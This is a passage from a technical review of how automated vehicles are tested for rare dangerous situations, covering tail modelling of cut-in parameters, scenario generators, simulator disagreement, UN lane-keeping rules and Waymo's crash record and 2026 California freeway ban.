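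Correlation alone also does not determine how often two parameters are extreme together. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.5 and one is beyond its one-in-1,000 level, the probability that the other is beyond its own one-in-1,000 level depends on the form of their dependence. The probability is about 5% with the dependence of a joint normal distribution and about 26% with that of a joint Student *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. At more extreme levels, the normal probability falls toward zero, while the Student *t* probability levels off at 25%.

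Karunakaran and colleagues described their seven lane-change parameters with three kinds of distribution and searched for a crash under each. With independent distributions, the search produced a car that started its lane change ahead of the tested vehicle but then hit it from behind, which resembled nothing in the recordings. A joint normal distribution led to a side collision that looked more plausible. A joint distribution with several peaks led to a cut-in that was slightly too close, from outside the tested system's limited field of view.

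They also calculated how likely each crash was under the recorded data, and the several-peaked version scored highest by a wide margin. But they used the same fitted distribution as the standard of comparison, which gave that version an advantage. The data are also thin for seven dimensions. Splitting each parameter's range in half creates 128 cells, and 81 cut-ins leave at least 47 of them empty.

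### Percentiles among natural futures

A value can be extreme in one traffic situation and ordinary in another. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore judge how extreme a scenario is by comparing it with what could naturally have followed from the same moment. They base the comparison on the smallest post-encroachment time between the tested vehicle and its neighbours. In highD, that time is 1 s or less in 32% of recordings with three to five vehicles and in 61% of those with nine or more. A value of 1 s would be at about the 68th percentile of risk in light traffic, but only the 39th in dense traffic.

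Their method starts from a "history", just under a second of recorded motion, and generates the next seven seconds:

1. A neural network estimates the distribution of post-encroachment times that could follow the history. Each history has only one recorded future, so the network learns from about 9,900 different recordings.
2. The tester requests a risk percentile *p*. The target is the post-encroachment time that a share 1 − *p* of natural futures would not exceed. For *p* = 0.9, it marks off the most dangerous tenth.
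3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into vehicle paths in many small steps, generates a future for all the vehicles together. During the last 15 of its 50 steps, the program nudges the paths toward the target.

Liu and colleagues tested 96 histories at five percentiles, with three random starts each, for 1,440 requests. The generated future fell within 0.05 of the requested percentile in 1,422 cases, or 98.75%. Without nudging, the same model met 25% of requests, and generators that took no account of the percentile met 13% to 16%. When they used time to collision in car-following, the method met 98.6% of requests without retraining the generator.

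This is good evidence of control over ordinary and moderately risky futures, but the highest request was 0.9, a level that one natural future in ten exceeds. The tolerance would also be useless much farther out. A future at the 95th percentile would satisfy a request for the 99.999th, although futures beyond the 95th are 5,000 times as common as those beyond the 99.999th. The scoring uses the same estimated distribution that sets the targets, so the 98.75% score measures how well the generator follows that estimate. Liu and colleagues separately checked the estimate against 11,649 recordings and found errors of about one percentage point over the range that sets the riskier targets, but did not check the far tail.

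All the data came from highD, so the results do not cover junctions, pedestrians or motorways in other countries. A low post-encroachment time on a motorway may also reflect only close following. In one example, the main change at higher percentiles was that two cars drove faster at a similar distance apart.

The researchers then put a simple rule-based planner into the generated traffic. It braked hard in 3.8% of scenarios at the 10th percentile, 4.5% at the 70th and 12.9% at the 90th. In every collision, the planner was hit from behind by a car that followed a fixed path and could not react. Most of the added difficulty appeared between the 70th and 90th percentiles, which suggests that measuring a failure rate would require testing at many more levels above the 90th.

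A percentile of this kind also leaves out how common the history is. A mild future after a lorry has shed its load may be rarer in traffic than a one-in-1,000 future after an ordinary moment. To estimate risk, the tester needs both the probability of the history and the probability of the future given that history.

### Scenarios built from crash records

Crash records can help make up for the shortage of extreme values, and two methods from 2026 use language models to turn the records into tests. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A language model rewrote the crash descriptions, converted them into simulator settings and adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

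Their filtering removed most of the crash reports before the first test. Excluding reports with redacted descriptions left 1,911. Keeping only crashes in which both parties were going straight or turning, which were easy to simulate, left 235. Of these, 91% happened at intersections, and only nine crashes happened in roadworks. The filter also removed lane changes, so the tests could not include a cut-in.

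Parashar and Fan sorted the 235 records into 20 groups and built one scenario from each to avoid repeating the most common crash. Three of the 20 scenarios involved roadworks, a much larger share than in the records, and in these the simple driving model under test often ran into traffic cones. For at least one group, the record had no useful information about the crash and the language model invented a plausible account, so a scenario "from crash data" can contain events that nobody recorded.

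*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, a system designed to simulate realistic behaviour before an impact. CrashSim takes an ordinary recorded scene, finds a similar real crash in a small library of reconstructions and uses that crash's timing to guide the simulated vehicles. Drivers in real crashes spent 32% of the modelled sequence on an emergency response such as braking. The share was 22% in CrashSim's crashes and 12% without the library.

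CrashSim also uses NHTSA statistics on crash types. About 9% of its crashes would have to change category to match the real mix, compared with 28% without the component that interprets each scene. Despite the statistics, lane-change crashes remained too common because the ordinary scenes it started from contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

A more basic problem affects any set of crash records. Let *p(x)* be the density of situation *x* in traffic, *c(x)* the probability that the recorded driver crashes in it, and *C* that driver's overall crash probability. The density of *x* among crashes is then

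*p(x)·c(x)/C*.

Crash records alone cannot separate *p* from *c*. Suppose 30% of cut-in crashes happen on wet roads. If 10% of all cut-ins happen on wet roads, a cut-in there is 3.9 times as likely to end in a crash as one on a dry road. If 40% of all cut-ins happen on wet roads, a cut-in there is less likely to end in a crash than one on a dry road, perhaps because drivers take more care.

Recorded crashes also depend on who or what was driving. Peng and colleagues' reconstructions come from a study of human drivers, so they contain few situations that people handle easily, even if software fails in them. Importance-sampling weights cannot correct for situations that never appear in the tests. Records of automated vehicles' crashes are more relevant, but they reflect the roads those vehicles used and the software they ran. Both kinds of record are better suited to suggesting tests than to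 estimating how often a new vehicle will crash.

### Foreseeable and preventable cut-ins

Regulators have to decide how far into the tail a vehicle must be safe. Under UN Regulation 157, UNECE's lane-keeping rule, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

For cut-ins, the rule turns "preventable" into numbers. The system must avoid a crash if the other car holds its lower speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s, and if the time to collision exceeds

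*v*/(2·6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the car's front wheel is 30 cm inside the lane. This is the cut-in condition from the start, with a delay of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The example vehicle with a delay of 0.5 s needs 13.3 m, so if it began to react only at that point, it would fail the rule at gaps between the two.

In situations without a formula, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The rule's guidance models this driver largely on Japanese research. The driver notices a car once it has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 *g* within 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 21 m at the moment of noticing to avoid a collision.

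What counts as foreseeable depends on how parameter values are distributed in real traffic. Under the safety framework of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, analysts derive parameter ranges from recorded driving and assess whether a careful driver could avoid a crash within them. They have to decide where each range ends, for example at a chosen percentile.

That decision is subject to the problems of tail fitting. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean under the normal distribution but 5.1 under the Student *t* in the earlier table. Cutting three independent parameters at their 99th percentiles excludes about 3% of situations, not 1%. If the parameters are dependent, the remaining box can still contain combinations that never occur. A limit drawn around the joint distribution avoids both effects, but it requires a good fit in all dimensions at once.

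### The rules in late 2026

The lane-keeping rule has expanded since 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) sets out the changes that raised the rule's maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added lane changes. A copy of the amended text from the automotive information service MarkLines still includes guidance on critical traffic disturbances.

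On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a broader set of rules alongside it, the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Straits Times gives January 2027 as the effective date.

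The new draft UN regulation relies less on fixed limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft as based on a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single numerical threshold. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which include a safety management system, requirements for the manufacturer's testing, and monitoring after deployment. It lists no percentile. Countries that apply the regulation must still put it through their own national procedures.

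The effect of these requirements may depend largely on how authorities interpret them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on evidence, which UNECE's working party was due to consider in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working party plans at least two more rounds of amendments. A manufacturer could still use a percentile to argue that its tests cover foreseeable traffic, but assessors would have to judge the choice of percentile as part of the whole case.

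### Dangers beyond the cut-off

A percentile limit excludes the rarest situations by design, and critics can object that these are the ones that kill people. The Ann Arbor data support this objection, because the cars met about 131,000 closing lane changes per million miles. A limit at the 99.9th percentile would exclude 131 of those, 44 times the number of crashes human drivers have over the same distance. Most of the 131 would end safely, but a vehicle that crashed in 5% of them would have more than twice the human crash rate from cut-ins alone.

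About one cut-in in 44,000 would exceed a limit set to exclude only three cut-ins per million miles. The Ann Arbor recordings, though large, contain only about four such cut-ins.

Defenders of a cut-off can argue that testing has to stop somewhere, and that limiting the tests need not limit what the vehicle must do. UNECE's lane-keeping rule supports this reading. It separately requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, whether or not the collision was foreseeable, and it requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout the system's lifetime. Some of the excluded situations are also ones that no driver could prevent.

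The reply works if the manufacturer estimates the risk beyond the limit and includes it in the safety case. A pass within the limit doesn't prove that this risk is small, because the tests provide no data beyond the limit. Monitoring can provide some of the missing data. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet about three cut-ins a week beyond the one-in-44,000 level, so a serious weakness could show up within months, but only after the fleet had exposed other road users to it.

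## Road evidence: whether simulated failures are real and where actual failures fall

Most of the failures described so far happened in a simulator, and a vehicle that fails there may not fail on a road. Simulators often differ in which tests end in failure, especially near the boundary of the failure region. Vehicles in service give more direct evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But in November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after incidents that could not be described by gaps and speeds alone.

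### Repeating a test in one simulator

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each without changing the driving software. In 96 of them, the number of violations, such as collisions or ignored red lights, differed between runs. At least three different results occurred in 46 scenarios. The runs nearly always began to diverge within the first few simulation steps.

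They also tested a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, where results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The driving software and scenarios differed too, so the two figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the simulators.

A change in the number of violations does not always turn a pass into a failure. A cut-in on a three-lane motorway, one of the least stable CARLA scenarios, had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car pulled ahead before changing lanes, and a severe collision ended the tested vehicle's drive. In another, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the tested vehicle recovered from a milder collision and completed the route.

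Collisions with other vehicles varied more between runs than most other violations. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known problem in CARLA's collision detection as a possible reason.

This variation makes search results look more reliable than they are, because a search keeps the runs that happened to crash. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 2% chance of a crash. Running each one once produces about 20 crashes, but running those 20 again produces 0.4 on average. Discarding the crashes that don't recur may also be a mistake, because the same small chance of a crash might exist on the road. Repeating each test and recording the share of runs that fail avoids both errors but takes more simulator time.

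### Repeating a test in different simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity by testing three lane-keeping systems, which steer a car from camera images. Each test was a road of five segments, each with an angle and a length, and the system failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane.

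Their method, MultiSim, is a genetic algorithm that runs every road in two simulators. It favours roads that differ from earlier tests and make the car stray far in both simulators, with similar results. The researchers then reran a sample of the failures five times each in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

On average, MultiSim's share of valid failures was 66% higher than that of single-simulator searches. An earlier version of the paper, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, covers only one of the three systems, DAVE-2. In that version, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for single-simulator searches. For another system, TCP, fewer than a quarter of the failures from any single-simulator search also occurred in the other simulators.

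The share of valid failures depended heavily on which simulators MultiSim combined. For DAVE-2, it was 99% with BeamNG and Donkey but only 55% with BeamNG and Udacity. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as in the other two simulators, which may have caused failures unrelated to the driving system.

The validation was somewhat stricter for single-simulator searches. Their failures had to recur in all five reruns in each of two other simulators, while MultiSim's had to recur in all five reruns in one. If a car fails on a road 90% of the time in every simulator, that failure has a 35% chance of passing the stricter check and a 59% chance of passing the easier one.

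Single-simulator searches also found more failures in total. For DAVE-2, the best one found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair, so a tester could search in one simulator and then check the results in another. Using two simulators from the start had a clearer advantage for TCP. MultiSim found its first valid failure after 31% to 41% of the search time on average, compared with 59% to 80% for the single-simulator searches.

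### Disagreement near the failure boundary

Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads would give different results in the BeamNG and Donkey simulators. The predicted disagreements lay between the regions of passing and failing roads.

The cut-in formula shows why. Suppose one simulator lets the automated vehicle brake at 6 m/s² and another at 5.5 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of 13.3 m in the first and 14.1 m in the second. Both simulators show a crash with a gap of 5 m and a pass with a gap of 20 m, but with a gap of 13.7 m, the first shows a pass and the second shows a crash.

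Small errors of this kind can greatly change an estimated failure rate. In the earlier example, where the failure boundary is 4.24 standard deviations from the mean, half of all failures lie within 0.15 standard deviations of the boundary. If a simulator placed the boundary 0.15 standard deviations too far out, the estimated rate would therefore be half the true rate. If it placed the boundary too close by the same amount, the estimate would be nearly double.

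Keeping only the failures that recur in every simulator removes artefacts, but it also tends to remove real failures close to the boundary of the failure region, which are often the most probable ones in traffic. The failures most likely to remain are those deep inside the region, such as a cut-in at 2 m and 20 m/s.

### Cheap and detailed simulators

*SimFusion* pairs a fast simulator with a detailed one. The fast one simplifies how the vehicle moves and gives one of the two tested systems the exact positions of other road users instead of simulated sensor data. The developers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. Their verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX.

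These figures overstate how well the simulators agree on failures, because almost all of the agreement was on safe scenarios. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. If that share was the same for each system, then of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX. Even two simulators that each independently showed failures in a random 10% of scenarios would agree on 82% of all scenarios.

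The published results conflict on whether the simpler simulator mostly missed failures or mostly produced false ones. But it was clearly a poor guide to dangerous cut-ins. Six searches that used it, each with at least 600 tests, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

SimFusion predicts, from a scenario's parameters, whether a simulator that needs less computation will agree with a more detailed one. It uses the first if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8 and the detailed one otherwise. Across three test tasks, it found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, compared with 74 for searches in the detailed simulator alone, and needed 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator.

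However, the developers also used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of the scenarios that SimFusion had accepted as safe after a less detailed simulation. Of the scenarios with emergency braking for a pedestrian, 20% failed, as did 16% of those with FrenetiX. A failure rate based on SimFusion's classifications would omit these failures.

"Confirmed" here means a failure also occurred in the detailed simulator. Some of these failures were near misses, such as the vehicle moving within 1 m of a pedestrian. Neither SimFusion nor MultiSim included a real-road test, so a failure that recurs in several simulators could still come from a simplification they share.

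### Comparing rates in simulation and on the road

Zhao and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the earlier comparison of chosen tests and ordinary traffic, propose checking a simulator by its failure rate. Let *Pᵣ* be the rate estimated from road tests and *Pₛ* the rate estimated from simulation. The simulator passes if

Pr(|*Pₛ* − *Pᵣ*| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*,

where *ε* is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − *α* the required confidence. The difference has three sources: chance in the road sample, chance in the simulated sample, and the simulator's own bias. More testing reduces the first two but not the third.

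In their example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The tester accepts a difference of up to 2 percentage points and requires a probability of 0.95:

| Simulated scenarios | Near misses | Simulated rate | Probability that the difference is below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| 2,000 after improving the simulator | 58 | 2.90% | just over 0.95 |

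The simulator fails at first and passes after the improvement. The rise from 0.83 to 0.91 comes mostly from the higher simulated rate in the second row, not from the extra runs. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the result only to 0.84, and further runs could not have raised it above about 0.85. The 500 road scenarios cause most of the uncertainty, which more simulator runs cannot reduce.

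The test works much worse for rare failures. If a vehicle crashes in 1 in 100,000 road scenarios, there is a 99.5% chance that 500 road scenarios contain no crash. A simulator in which the vehicle never crashes would match that result. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in safety work. They suggest adding evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and development, which would require a Bayesian version of the test that they have not yet worked out.

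A simulator can also match the real-world failure rate while producing different failures. It might, for example, produce too many crashes in fast cut-ins and none at roadworks. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a hazard missing from the simulator can be catastrophic.

Measuring a real failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% requires about 96 failures, which would take about 9.6 million scenarios to observe. At the frequency of closing lane changes recorded around Ann Arbor, a car would have to drive about 73 million miles to meet that many scenarios, so only a large fleet in service can supply the sample.

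### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 instead of the 58 expected from human drivers.

The reduction differed between types of crash, as these examples from the injury data show:

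| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. Most of the remaining injury crashes are therefore of common types. Crash type alone doesn't show whether the failures lie in the tails, because a rear-end crash can result from an ordinary gap and speed or from a very unusual combination of the two.

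The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction alone cannot explain the result.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large difference. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). TechSpot calls the study independent, but Waymo features a statement from the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

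The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the roughly 275 million miles without a death that they require to show it is no worse than human drivers. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it may not be the right comparison for a city taxi service.

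### The freeway restrictions

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

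California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The company then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was its second there in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

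The low injury rate and the restriction are consistent with each other, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything doesn't count toward a crash rate. Regulators can reasonably act before someone is hurt, particularly where workers may be standing in the road. But the incidents alone don't show how Waymo's freeway risk compares with that of human drivers, who also enter closures by mistake.

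### Classifying four failures

A failure can come from an extreme value of a known parameter, from a rare combination of values, or from something missing from the tester's list of parameters. The two freeway incidents and two Autoware faults that Liu and colleagues found in simulated traffic can be sorted in this way:

| Failure | What appears to have caused it | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
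| Waymo cars enter a construction closure | A temporary change to where cars may drive | Missing from a list of gaps and speeds; a rare value if the list includes roadworks |
| Waymo car tries to pass a traffic break | The purpose of the patrol cars' manoeuvre | Missing from the list |
| Autoware gets stuck in a roundabout | Particular relative positions of two cars | Rare combination |
| Autoware stops in a left turn on green | Prediction software that ignores traffic lights | None of the three: a failure at ordinary values |

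The mistakes at the closure are hard to explain as an unlucky combination of small deviations, because three cars made the same mistake at the same place. This suggests that something about the closure itself made the mistake likely, but news accounts don't describe its signs or cones in enough detail to identify the cause. Roadworks in general are foreseeable, since they already appear in the crash records that Parashar and Fan used to build tests.

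The gaps and speeds in the traffic break may have been ordinary. A few slow vehicles with free road ahead are normally a reason to overtake. Overtaking was wrong here because the patrol cars were deliberately holding traffic back, and no search over gap, closing speed and braking strength could have found that failure.

None of the four failures is a clear case of one extreme parameter value. However, they cannot be used to estimate how common each class is, because reporters and regulators notice strange incidents more readily than routine ones, and the two Autoware faults come from a system that crashed far more often than human drivers.

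The classification also depends on when the tester writes the parameter list. Once developers have added "police traffic break" as a yes-or-no parameter, the incident becomes a rare value of a known parameter. If testers can extend the list after each failure, they can place every failure in a tail, so the claim that failures cluster in tails can only be tested against a list written beforehand.

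### Koopman's argument and the replies

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that unusual events are so varied that each fix removes little risk. He uses "heavy tail" to refer to the number of kinds of event. Each kind may be extremely rare, but there are so many that a vehicle keeps meeting new ones. This differs from a heavy-tailed parameter, where a single quantity such as road friction sometimes takes an extreme value.

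Suppose two vehicles each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, and developers repair each kind perfectly the first time it occurs. The first vehicle has 10 kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000, all equally frequent:

| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Risk left after 10 million miles | 37% | 99.99% |
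| Risk left after 271 million miles | practically none | 99.7% |

Both vehicles start with the same failure rate. Without repairs, each would meet about ten surprises in ten million miles. The first vehicle's surprises would be of only about six kinds, while nearly all of the second's would be different, so only the repeats distinguish the two vehicles. If most surprises are new, repairs are barely reducing the risk. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on the failure rate, *N*/(*et*), is too loose to be reassuring in the second case. With *N* = 100,000 faults and *t* = 271 million miles, the bound is 136 failures per million miles, far above the actual rate of one.

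Waymo's vehicles have injury crashes, surprising or not, at 18% of the human rate. Any risk added by unusual events has therefore not cancelled the gains in common situations such as intersections. A vehicle can be much safer than human drivers on average without having met every kind of rare event. These data cover injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven, but they are weak evidence about deaths and weaker evidence about freeways.

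Another reply is that one repair can deal with many related kinds of event. If the 100,000 kinds come in groups of 100 and each repair fixes a whole group, 271 million miles would remove 24% of the risk instead of 0.3%. A general rule to slow down near any unfamiliar obstruction might be such a repair. The California regulator's account is evidence against this reply, because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after corrective actions. Either the repairs were too narrow or roadworks vary more than the developers expected.

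Developers can also generate rare events instead of waiting for them, for example with Waymo's World Model, a generative model that produces simulated driving scenes. This could add variety, since a developer who has seen one closure can generate many versions of it. But nobody knows how often a generated scene would occur in traffic, so counting failures in these scenes does not give a failure rate. Their fidelity is also harder to check, because there may be no road recordings of the event to compare them with.

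Koopman's argument is strongest for severe crashes, where a few rare kinds of event could make up most of the remaining risk. It is weaker as an objection to deploying a vehicle that is already much safer in common situations. How strongly it applies to Waymo depends on how many kinds of failure remain and how often each occurs, neither of which can be inferred from the company's published crash rates.

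### What public records leave out

Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crash reports behind its figures, so outsiders can check the counts against the reports it files with NHTSA. Researchers can use those reports to compare crash rates, but to place failures within parameter distributions they would also need the gap, speed and other values for each crash and for the far more numerous encounters that ended safely. As with crash databases, researchers cannot separate how often a situation occurs from how dangerous it is without data on the safe encounters.

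The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car while it was in use. This matches the police data, which exclude uninvolved vehicles. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash is not counted. The comparison omits near misses and entries into road closures too, and these become public only if a regulator, a reporter or a passer-by reveals them.

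A total taken over 271 million miles also combines many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was driving roughly 4 million miles a week by the spring. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, it might take several weeks to distinguish the change from chance, and a new failure that occurred once in 100 million miles might not appear for months.

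The most useful missing record for judging whether simulated failures are real is a list of the failures developers predicted before their cars met them on the road. Public accounts don't establish whether Waymo had found a failure at construction closures in simulation before November. If it had, the incident would confirm that the simulated failure was real and raise doubts about the repair. If it had not, the incident would expose a gap in the tests.
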